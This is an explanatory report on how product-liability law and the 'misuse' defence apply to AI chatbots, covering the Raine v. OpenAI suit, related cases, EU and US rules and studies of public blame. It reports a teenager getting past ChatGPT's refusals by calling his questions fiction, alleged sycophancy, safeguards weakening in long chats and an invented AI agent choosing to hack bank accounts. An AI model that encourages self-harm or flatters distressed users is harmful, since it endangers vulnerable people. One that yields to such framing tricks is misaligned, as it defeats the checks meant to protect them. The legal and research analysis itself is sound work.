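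Sharing fault between maker and user has a milder effect. A maker that left out the safeguard would be responsible only for the harm the safeguard could have prevented, which is $20 per user. If juries assigned 60% of the fault to the people who misused the product and were hurt, the maker would owe $8, still more than the safeguard costs. At 80%, it would owe $4, and a maker interested only in money would leave the safeguard out even though users would be better off with it. These figures hold only if every victim sues and wins. Many don't, so the actual incentive to add the safeguard is weaker.

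Courts limit which misuses count as foreseeable because manufacturers would otherwise have to prepare for everything. In Compliance Magazine quotes one judge who excluded "the far reaches of pessimistic imagination". But rulings are hard to predict. Courts have found it foreseeable that a baby would drink furniture polish from a bright red container resembling a soft drink, but not that someone would hurl a beer bottle at a utility pole. They have ruled both ways in cases where young people rocked a vending machine until it fell on them.

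This uncertainty gives companies reasons both to look for misuse and to avoid looking. In Compliance Magazine warns that a hazard listed in a company's own risk assessment, or a warning it gives after a sale, may later be used as evidence that it foresaw the misuse. But the magazine also calls a careful assessment by experienced people part of the best defence. A red team's report could similarly help the victim if the company ignored a jailbreak it described, or help the company if the company fixed what it reasonably could.

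Misuse can also become foreseeable after a sale, as more people do it. A manufacturer might then have to warn customers or recall the product, even if the original design was not defective. This could matter more for AI than for saws, because a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can monitor how people use it and change it for everyone at once.

### When someone else gets hurt

Hood and Martinez hurt themselves, but the victim is often someone else, who had no chance to follow the warnings. The Open Casebook also includes the case of Matthew McConnell, an eleven-month-old whose babysitter left him alone in a high chair without fastening the straps. He slid down, caught his neck on the tray and suffered severe brain damage. The chair had warnings against leaving children unattended or unstrapped, and the babysitter was looking after more children than the law allowed. In 2003, a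 judge threw out the manufacturing defect claim but let most of the family's other claims against the manufacturer proceed.

Manufacturers are harder to hold responsible when the user commits a crime. In *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation* (7th Cir. 1967), a man injured by a speeding driver argued that the company should have designed its cars to avoid injuring people like him. He did not claim that a defect had kept the driver from going more slowly. The court rejected his claim, relying on its earlier decision in *Evans*. Ten years later, it overruled *Evans* and the parts of *Schemel* that depended on it.

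In *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022), Georgia's Supreme Court held that a manufacturer's duty to design against foreseeable risks has no blanket exception for intentional or wrongful use by someone other than the victim. The plaintiff said he was badly hurt by a driver who was using a Snapchat filter that displayed her speed. The court did not decide whether Snapchat had designed the filter badly.

The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act gives American gun makers a protection that most manufacturers lack. Congress passed it in 2005, after many cities had sued the industry, and it bars most suits against makers and sellers of guns over harm from someone else's criminal use. One exception covers companies that knowingly break laws on selling or marketing guns. Families of people murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School relied on that exception to sue Remington, and they settled for $73 million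 in 2022. In 2025, the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's attempt to use the same exception against American manufacturers.

The Act also allows some claims about defective designs. But if someone fired the gun deliberately and committed a crime by doing so, the law treats that act as the only legal cause of the injury. The design claim would then fail even if the victim's lawyer proved that the shooting was foreseeable and that a cheap lock would have prevented it. In the example above, the counted saving would be zero however often the misuse happened.

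Supporters of the Act argue that a lawful business shouldn't pay for crimes committed with a product that works as designed, and that many lawsuits, even weak ones, could bankrupt it. The Act addresses these serious concerns, but in doing so it removes much of the financial reason to make guns harder for criminals to use. No federal statute gives AI companies the same protection, so their cases depend on ordinary arguments about foreseeability, design and causation. The lawsuits by families such as Adam Raine's are among the first tests of how those arguments apply to chatbots.

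Product liability mainly covers injury to people and damage to property. The fake bank messages cost the retired teacher £9,000 but caused neither, so an American court would probably reject a claim like hers before considering misuse. She might have a claim under other laws, such as those on fraud or banking, but product liability does little to make chatbot companies prevent scams.

### New rules for software and AI

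The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, although a major software update may bring one under the new rules. The new directive expressly includes software and AI, and victims do not have to prove that the maker was careless.

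Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use. According to the directive's introduction, this includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the behaviour of children. That may be narrower than the American idea of foreseeable misuse. Ford could foresee that Leleux would speed, but few people would consider it reasonable to drive at over 100 miles an hour after a night of drinking.

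The directive is stricter with makers when a third party contributes to the harm. The maker of a defective product can't reduce what it owes the victim by blaming, for example, a hacker who exploited the flaw. The victim's own fault can still reduce or cancel the award. For prompt injection, this rule is almost the reverse of the American gun statute, because the attacker's crime does not excuse the company whose defective product the attacker exploited. The directive covers injury, property damage and loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses like the teacher's.

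The EU AI Act addresses misuse before harm occurs. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The clause on interaction would fit a case in which one company's AI agent manipulates another's. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks from such misuse, reduce them by design as far as technically feasible, and inform users about the risks that remain. This order resembles the Third Restatement's preference for design over warnings.

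The European Commission has proposed delaying these duties, until as late as December 2027 for many systems. The duties could also affect lawsuits. Under the new directive, if a victim shows that a product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that happened, the court presumes the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. A provider that never considered foreseeable misuse could therefore find it harder to defend itself.

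California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, removes one defence based on system failure. Someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But the law keeps other defences, including arguments about foreseeability, causation and the fault of other people. A company can still argue that it could not have foreseen how a user misused its system, so AB 316 may give defendants more reason to call a harm misuse.

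The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products throughout the United States, where courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. People could sue developers over unreasonable designs and inadequate warnings. A business that deployed someone else's system could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Misuse would thus also become a reason to move liability from the company that built the AI to the company that deployed it.

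### Whether makers should answer for users' choices

Many people find it unfair that a company should pay when an adult reads a warning and ignores it. In the Texas case, the dissenting judges thought Goodrich's warning made the tyre reasonably safe as a matter of law. Careful customers also have a complaint, because they help pay to protect careless ones. In the example above, the safeguard would cost 10,000 users $50,000 in total and prevent less than half of one case on average, which is $125,000 for each case prevented. That is good value when each case costs $500,000, but people who may never misuse anything would still help pay for it.

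Making warnings longer can't settle the matter. Hood argued that Ryobi should have explained that removing the guards could make the blade fly off. The judges replied that labels describing every possible accident would be too long to read. In Compliance Magazine makes a similar point about design, arguing that if companies could never rely on warnings, they could sell only products with no significant risk, which is almost impossible for most products.

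The main reply is that poor design causes many user errors, as it did when even skilled pilots confused cockpit controls. A careful customer who pays $5 for a safeguard is therefore partly buying protection against their own mistakes. At the trial over Martinez's tyre, a Goodrich engineer agreed that design matters more than warnings because people always encounter the design but may not see a warning.

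This reply is strongest for slips, such as mistaking one lever or rim for another. It is weaker for Hood, who chose to work without the guards. Still, the guards had stopped him from finishing a cut, and In Compliance Magazine notes that a design difficult to use as intended can make misuse more likely. An AI safeguard that keeps blocking honest requests may likewise encourage people to try to get around it.

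When the misuse is a crime, the better argument for safer design is that the victim did not choose the risk and often could not have prevented it, while the maker may be able to prevent it cheaply. User error has little to do with it, because a fraudster isn't making a mistake. Punishing the fraudster is still important, but many fraudsters are hard to find. Yet a maker should not have to pay for every crime it could foresee, since almost anyone who sells a kitchen knife can foresee a stabbing. Under the risk-utility test, the victim would have to identify a safer design that left the product useful. A filter that blocked one scam in a thousand and half of all ordinary emails would fail that test, no matter how foreseeable the scams were.

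## How the misuse defence is argued in lawsuits over chatbots

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In November, OpenAI responded that he had misused ChatGPT. Lawyers on both sides are now making arguments about a chatbot that other lawyers made about saws and tyres. No court has yet ruled on their arguments.

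### What the parents say was wrong with ChatGPT

Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* describes a student who began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and came to treat it as his closest confidant. His family's lawyers argue that GPT-4o, the model he used, had a defective design and came without adequate warnings. They bring each claim under both strict liability, which doesn't require proof that OpenAI was careless, and negligence, which does.

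The design claim depends largely on the instructions OpenAI wrote for its models. The family's lawyers say these changed twice:

| Date | Instruction on suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|
| July 2022 to May 2024 | Refuse such requests outright |
| From 8 May 2024 | Let users "feel heard and understood", never "change or quit the conversation", and do not encourage or enable self-harm |
| From 12 February 2025 | "Take extra care in risky situations"; the subject is no longer on the list of disallowed content |

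The Raines argue that OpenAI made these changes to keep people talking. They say their son went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day in April, and that his messages about self-harm increased tenfold. The timing fits their argument, but a teenager whose condition was getting worse might have written more whatever the rules were. Their lawyers also mostly date the end of outright refusals to May 2024, but once to February 2025. The difference matters because he had not started using ChatGPT by May 2024.

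Edelson PC argues that a safer design was possible because ChatGPT used to refuse these requests and still refuses to reproduce copyrighted books. This is good evidence that OpenAI could have built a firm refusal, but weaker evidence that refusing would have been safer, since a person in despair may need more from a reply than someone asking for a copyrighted book. In September 2025, a group of clinicians suggested a middle option, in which ChatGPT would respond to any suicidal thoughts by immediately saying that it was not human and directing the user to a trusted person or a crisis line.

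The lawyers also criticise how OpenAI tested the model. GPT-4o scored 100% on a test of requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it with conversations of several turns. The second test may have been harder in other ways, but it was much closer to how Adam Raine used the product.

His parents claim that OpenAI did not warn families that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT or that its safeguards had limits. They say adequate warnings would have let them prevent or monitor his use.

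### Five words for misuse

In its answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. Futurism quotes the company's fallback argument, that any cause lay at least partly in his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". Defendants often list every defence they might need, so the length of the list says little about how much weight OpenAI will put on each term. But the terms raise different questions:

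| Term | What OpenAI could point to | What the Raines could reply |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse or improper use | Its terms forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and forbid bypassing safeguards | Breaking a rule does not make a use unforeseeable |
| Unauthorized use | Users under 18 need a parent's permission | ChatGPT might have given the same answers to a teenager with permission |
| Unintended use | OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT as a crisis service | Makers must also consider foreseeable uses they did not intend |
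| Unforeseeable use | His way round the safeguards, if it was unusual enough | OpenAI had written instructions for conversations about suicide |

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* lists the three rules that OpenAI accused Raine of breaking. Jay Edelson, his family's lawyer, replied that Raine had broken them by "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

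OpenAI's other arguments concern causation and could succeed even if the court rejected every word in the table. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the teenager had told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts several years before he first used it. According to MLex (2025), OpenAI also said he had told the chatbot that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help.

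OpenAI's public statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), was gentler. It refers to "difficult facts" about his mental health and circumstances but does not mention misuse. OpenAI argued there that the family had quoted his chats selectively, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal. By 17 December, the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

### Whether he got round the safeguards

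OpenAI says ChatGPT directed the teenager to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, the company also says he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings. On this view, the safeguards worked until he got around them.

His parents say the safeguards often did nothing. According to their lawyers, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but never ended a conversation or notified anyone. They say ChatGPT often gave no warning even in a first exchange, so the weakening of safeguards over long conversations can't be the whole explanation.

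Both sets of figures could be accurate. If there were only slightly more than 100 referrals, and each answered a different flagged message, more than 250 flagged messages still got no referral. ChatGPT could also give a referral and a dangerous answer in the same conversation. The number of referrals shows that one safeguard operated, but not that ChatGPT was safe overall.

The New York Times reported in August 2025 that he had learned to avoid refusals by saying his questions were for a story, and that ChatGPT had given him the idea by offering to help with writing. If the transcripts confirm this, he did jailbreak ChatGPT, but with a method that ChatGPT itself had suggested. That would weaken the comparison with Wilson Hood, who removed the guards from his saw against the maker's advice.

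### Whether OpenAI could have expected it

Under the foreseeable misuse doctrine, much depends on how broadly a judge describes the use. If the use was "a distressed teenager confides in ChatGPT", OpenAI could hardly call it unforeseeable. "A user hides his purpose to get past a safeguard" is also foreseeable, since OpenAI forbids it and tests its models against it. The company would have a stronger defence if the judge asked whether it could have foreseen the exact sequence of conversations that led to this death. But the judges in the Ford case asked whether Ford could have expected buyers to speed, not whether it could have predicted one drunken drive down a Louisiana back road.

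OpenAI has published figures on how common such conversations are. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, from October 2025, it estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Altman had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, which gives

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week

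OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people a week, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, though some of them may also be in the first group. The company warned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure. Even if the first estimate were ten times too high, the actual number would still be 120,000 people a week. By comparison, the family in the tyre case could cite 34 other lawsuits.

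These estimates came six months after Adam Raine's death, so they can't prove what OpenAI knew while he was alive. The instructions are better evidence of that, because OpenAI wouldn't have told its chatbot in May 2024 how to talk to people about suicide unless it expected them to bring the subject up. His flagged messages also suggest that OpenAI's software detected the danger in his case, although employees may never have read them.

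Such records, like other manufacturers' risk assessments, can help the people who sue, which may discourage companies from keeping them. Even without them, a jury would probably find it hard to believe that a company with hundreds of millions of users had never considered the risk of suicide among them.

OpenAI's terms of use may count for something as a warning, although banning a use also shows that the company thought of it. As a contract, they might limit what OpenAI owes, but only if they bind the user. In a KQED report on a lawsuit over xAI's chatbot Grok, the legal scholar Eric Goldman says courts are "inconsistent" on whether updated terms bind people and that the details of the screen presenting them "matter a ton". California also generally lets minors cancel their contracts, and lets their representatives do so if they die. OpenAI can still argue that the user ignored a warning,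 but the terms give it weak protection as a contract.

OpenAI can use its rule about parental permission to argue that the parents might have protected their son if he had asked them. This resembles the parents' own claim that they would have protected him if OpenAI had warned them, since both arguments depend on what the parents would have done with more information. OpenAI's argument is harder to make if the company knew that teenagers often signed up without asking.

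### Whether a person in crisis is a misuser

Adam Raine may have misused ChatGPT in the sense of breaking OpenAI's rules, but he wasn't a malicious user in the usual sense, because he wasn't trying to hurt anyone else. OpenAI built safeguards for people in crisis because such people use ChatGPT. If asking for help to harm oneself fell outside the product's expected uses, OpenAI would have built those safeguards for people it had no duty to protect.

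OpenAI has a more persuasive argument about responsibility. American courts traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, so they did not hold others legally responsible for a death their carelessness had contributed to, although there were exceptions. More than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning, and some will die whatever a chatbot tells them. The family must show that the design was a substantial factor in this death, which is difficult if he had been at risk for years. But a history of risk can also count against the company, because a product for the general public will reach people who are already vulnerable.

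Even if the claim succeeds, OpenAI could ask a California jury to reduce the award because the boy was partly at fault. Jurors would have to compare his conduct with that of a reasonable person his age, which is hard to do when the child was in a mental health crisis.

The misuse defence is harder to make in some of the newer suits. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, Charbel Habib, whose fifteen-year-old son Mathias died, said ChatGPT had made his son believe someone with his character was bound to suffer. He said the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. OpenAI may dispute that these conversations caused the death, but discussing Greek philosophy is an ordinary use of a chatbot.

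OpenAI has also described the problem as a system failure outside court. In August 2025, it acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training may degrade in long conversations, and The Decoder reports that an OpenAI developer called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned". The company can consistently believe that its training was weak, which gives its engineers something to fix, and that a user broke its rules, which gives its lawyers a defence.

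### How *Garcia* separated design from expression

Before a court can consider misuse of a product, it has to decide whether a chatbot is a product. The first important ruling came in a case against Character Technologies, whose Character.AI app lets people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The company argued that its characters' words were speech protected by the First Amendment, so a court should not hold it liable for them.

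In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. The alleged design defects included failing to confirm users' ages and making characters seem human. She also declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech.

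The Raines' claims can be sorted the same way. Turning ChatGPT's memory on by default was a design choice, and so was having no safeguard that ended a conversation, no matter how many messages the software flagged. A single cruel or reckless sentence looks more like expression. Sycophancy is harder to classify because OpenAI's training produces it, but users encounter it only in the chatbot's words. Conway resolved a similar difficulty by reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. That reasoning helps families, but if a judge applied it broadly, almost any bad output could support a design claim.

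Her ruling does not bind courts in California, and she did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death. No court will now decide those questions in Garcia's case, because in January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and with families in other states on undisclosed terms.

### When the user hurts someone else

The word "misuse" fits much better when a user attacks other people. In April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. A woman sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked the court in 2026 to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped the attack.

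The first argument applies differently to each type of claim. A duty to warn the police usually depends on knowing about a particular danger, so it matters whether OpenAI had good reason to suspect this user. A design claim depends on what kinds of use the company could expect. OpenAI publishes reports on criminals who use its models, so it would struggle to argue that it could not foresee violent users in general. Its better reply to a design claim would be that no reasonable safeguard could have detected the plan, or that the gunman would have acted anyway.

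The terms of use matter less in lawsuits over shootings, because the victims did not agree to them and are not partly to blame. OpenAI can still argue that the gunman's crime was the real cause of the harm.

In February 2026, another shooting took place at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The families of seven people killed or injured sued in April, accusing OpenAI of failing to notify the police about the alleged attacker. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that students, teachers and others who were present filed 30 more complaints in September. When a company relies on its abuse team to catch dangerous users, plaintiffs can ask what the team did after finding one.

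Two lawsuits over the same killing describe the ChatGPT user involved differently. A man killed his mother and then himself. Her estate is suing OpenAI in a California state court and treats him as her attacker. His estate is suing in federal court and presents him as also a victim of the product, claiming that ChatGPT drove him to both acts.

Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request for the federal case to wait for the state one, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*. He did so partly because a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and those may differ between self-harm and harm to others. The ruling was about timing, but it suggests that OpenAI's estimates of how many users are suicidal might not prove that it expected violence against others. The figures on psychosis could be more relevant.

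In April, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's ChatGPT account suspended until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). His former girlfriend claimed that he had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fed his delusions about her. The order treated the immediate danger as misuse, which made sense in an emergency, but it did not address the chatbot's alleged tendency to encourage delusions in other users.

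### Why the states sued over advertising

State attorneys general have mostly avoided asking what any one user did wrong. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in state court. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) begins by citing OpenAI's web page on parental controls and disputes it with the words "Not so." On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits.

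Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe, especially to parents, when they were harmful. The states' examples include encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. They also say OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent, and they cite the Hugging Face break-in. Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

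Misuse is a weaker defence against this kind of claim. If OpenAI told parents that its safeguards protected children, the main question is whether that was misleading, and evidence that a teenager easily got round them supports the state's case. The company could reply that it never promised perfect protection, or that phrases such as "trustworthy and reliable" are too vague to mislead anyone. It could also point to where it disclosed the safeguards' limits, such as its August 2025 post.

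This approach has a drawback for safety, because a company can sometimes correct a misleading advertising statement by making a more modest one, without changing the product. The states' allegations about unsafe design therefore also matter, since only those would require a better safeguard. Legal claims over advertising do cover harms that product liability tends to miss, including small financial losses from bad advice.

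### What the courts have accepted

The Raines' case is one of 12 California cases that Judge Stephen Murphy joined on 3 February in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). He paused them until a new judge took over. OpenAI supported joining the cases, while the Raines and the bank acting for the murdered mother's estate opposed it. The lawyers who asked for coordination expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in all their cases, so a ruling on misuse in one could affect many others.

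By August, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing the group and had approved the plaintiffs' leadership team (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). On 1 December, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) counted 33 coordinated suits. The litigation could last for years, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026).

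| Case | What a court has accepted | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | A chatbot app can be a product as far as its design is concerned | Defect and causation, which the settlement left undecided |
| *Raine* and the coordinated cases | The cases have enough in common to proceed together | Whether ChatGPT is a product, whether it was defective, and every form of the misuse defence |
| The son's estate | The federal suit need not wait for his mother's estate | Whether ChatGPT drove him to kill |
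| The alleged stalker | A temporary block on his account | Whether OpenAI is liable for what he did |
| Florida State University | No reported ruling on the motion to dismiss | Whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty |
| Tumbler Ridge | No reported ruling on liability | Whether OpenAI should have told the police |
| Florida and eight other states | No reported ruling on the claims | Whether OpenAI's safety claims were deceptive |

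The title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases" is an administrative label, and Murphy did not rule that ChatGPT is a product. The court in *Garcia* has so far accepted the families' framing most clearly, but it did so before any trial. No court in these cases has yet ruled on OpenAI's argument that breaking its terms made a use unforeseeable.

### What the companies changed

Both companies have changed their products since the first suits:

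| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls for ChatGPT |
| October 2025 | OpenAI updates ChatGPT's model to respond better to distress |
| November 2025 | Character.AI stops users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters |
| February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT and announces tests that simulate long conversations about mental health |

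OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) also promised a feature that would let adults choose a trusted person to be notified if they seemed to need help, and said that parents who use its parental controls receive safety notifications. In October 2025, the Raines' lawyers had written that the controls did not alert parents when a child discussed suicide, and that a reporter had bypassed them within minutes.

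On 14 October 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns and could now relax the restrictions in most cases.

The suits may have hastened some of these changes. OpenAI published its account of how its safeguards can weaken on the day the Raines sued, and the parental controls followed within weeks. But the company had been trying to reduce sycophancy since April 2025, and the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, began questioning chatbot companies about children that September. Bad publicity would also have given OpenAI a reason to act even without a lawsuit.

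The Raines could try to use ChatGPT's newer safeguards as evidence that a safer version was feasible. California does not let plaintiffs use later repairs to prove negligence, but its Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this rule does not cover strict liability. The court doubted that admitting such evidence would discourage repairs, because a company that left a dangerous product unchanged would risk many more lawsuits.

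## Who the public blames, and what that does to trust

If the chatbot lawsuits reach trial, jurors will have to divide responsibility between users and makers. People already do this informally as soon as they hear about a harm. Psychologists have measured how they divide the blame, first in studies of automated cars and more recently in studies of chatbots and AI agents.

### Drivers and their automated cars

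In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and Levine (2020) asked Americans about invented crashes that killed a pedestrian. In most of these crashes, the car had two drivers, one to steer and one to step in if the other made a mistake, and either could be a person or a machine. Participants rated each driver's responsibility on 100-point scales.

When only one driver made a mistake, people mainly blamed that driver, human or not. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, they blamed the person more:

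| Study | Participants | Extra points for the human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Two human or machine drivers | 786 | 16.9 |
| Shared control, compared with cars that had one driver | 382 | 17.5 |
| A choice between hitting one person and hitting five | 389 | 3.6 |
| Realistic newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| The same kind of articles, with a nationally representative sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

Awad and Levine concluded that the public might react too little to faults in automated cars, and that regulators should set safety standards instead of leaving them to juries. The national sample is the best guide to public opinion, and its 2.6-point gap is weak support for that prediction. Real crashes also involve videos, grieving families and lawyers, any of which could have a larger effect on public reaction.

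In the 786-person study, people blamed a machine less when it had a human partner. When a machine both steered and supervised, people gave it an average rating of 68. When a person supervised instead, the steering machine's rating fell to 57, although it had made the same mistake.

### The moral crumple zone

A crumple zone is the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term for people who take the blame when a complex system fails, even though they had little control over it. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation.

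One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the instrument the operators relied on gave a misleading reading. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error.

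Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots responded wrongly. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on that aircraft. Under the certification rules, an autopilot that hands control back with enough warning has worked correctly, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially fail.

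The Uber crash in 2018 followed the same pattern. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later charged the driver with negligent homicide, according to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which warns that AI companies can shift liability in the same way by putting a "human in the loop".

Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer rather than the technicians, who had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned. By the time the story became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the software. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mostly in the first days after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has examined the system.

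These cases show that operators can take too much of the blame, but not how often they do, because Elish chose them to illustrate the idea. It is also hard to prove that people blamed an operator too much without knowing how much blame was fair. Awad and Levine's comparison partly avoids this problem because the machine's mistake stayed the same and only its partner changed.

The idea of a crumple zone fits a patient who follows a chatbot's wrong advice about a medicine, since the patient had little chance of spotting the error. It does not fit a fraudster who orders a scam letter, because the fraudster had the control that the operators in Elish's cases lacked.

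### When an AI agent robs a bank

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments in Britain and the United States about a fictional hack of bank accounts. They varied who had chosen the crime, and participants rated how much the human and the AI were each to blame on separate scales from 0 to 100. Each version had about 50 to 90 participants.

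| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A user ordered the AI to hack the accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| A user asked the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both to seek money and to hack | 49.4 | 73.2 |
| The AI ordered a person to hack the accounts | 86.5 | 57.2 |
| The AI asked a person to make money, and the person chose hacking | 93.8 | 25.3 |

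Without being given any labels, participants separated misuse from system failure much as a safety team might. They mainly blamed the user when the user ordered the crime, and the AI when it chose the crime itself. But they judged people more harshly than AIs. A person who obeyed an order to hack got far more blame than an AI that did the same. Even the user who only asked for money got about 50 points of blame, which is a lot for an innocent request.

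Carro and Lagnado then added the AI's developer. In the version where the user ordered the hack, the developer had learned from tests that the AI could attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants still blamed the user most, but they thought the developer had contributed about as much to the harm as the user and was best placed to foresee it.

In the version where the AI chose the hack, the developer had skipped the tests. Adding the developer made little difference to how much participants blamed the AI, but it clearly reduced how much they blamed the user, even though this user had also left the AI unsupervised. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could have blamed everyone fully. Learning about another responsible human seems to have made the user look less responsible.

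A more technical description of the AI had a similar effect. When the story described it as a language model that planned the hack and a separate tool that carried it out, blame for the user who had only asked for money fell from about 50 to 28, even though the request was the same. The change in description made little difference when the user had ordered the crime.

### Blaming the company

People often blame the company first for ordinary chatbot harms. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) told 122 American students about a medical chatbot that recommended a dangerous home cure. Several patients went to hospital and one died. On average, the students rated the company's responsibility at 71 on a 100-point scale, the AI's at 49 and the patients' at 42.

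Who people blame also depends on what the chatbot did. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, 22 participants blamed the company when a chatbot claimed false authority, eight blamed the model and two blamed the user. When a chatbot hid how it had reached an answer, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Six blamed the user in a case of excessive flattery, and one of them said that users "just blindly trust" the chatbot. OpenAI, however, blamed its own training of the model for the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

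Participants in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) often thought AI companies were both best placed to address harms and most responsible for doing so, and wanted governments to make sure they did. Only 11.6% thought users should deal with some of the harms, for example by checking a chatbot's answers.

These results seem to contradict the studies of cars, perhaps because a patient using a medical chatbot has no duty comparable to a driver's recognised duty to watch the road. A company that describes its users as supervisors may therefore lead people to judge those users as they judge drivers.

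### Where the machine's share goes

A court can't make an AI system pay, so jurors who blame the machine have to move its share of the fault to someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested what happens to that share. They asked 199 Americans, acting as jurors, to each judge two invented cases of unintended harm, such as an AI agent deleting business data. Among the 190 who passed a comprehension check on both cases, 36% gave the AI itself some fault in at least one.

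The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault. Three of them had divided the fault in the same way, with 10% for the victim, 40% for the company that deployed the AI, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. They moved the AI's 15% differently:

| Juror | Victim | Company | User | What a victim who lost $100,000 could recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
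| Gave it all to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 |
| Spread it in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 |
| Moved it to the victim and user, and some of the company's share too | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 |

The last column applies where courts reduce the award by the victim's share of the fault. In a few American states, the victim would get nothing in any of the three cases, because any fault by the victim rules out an award.

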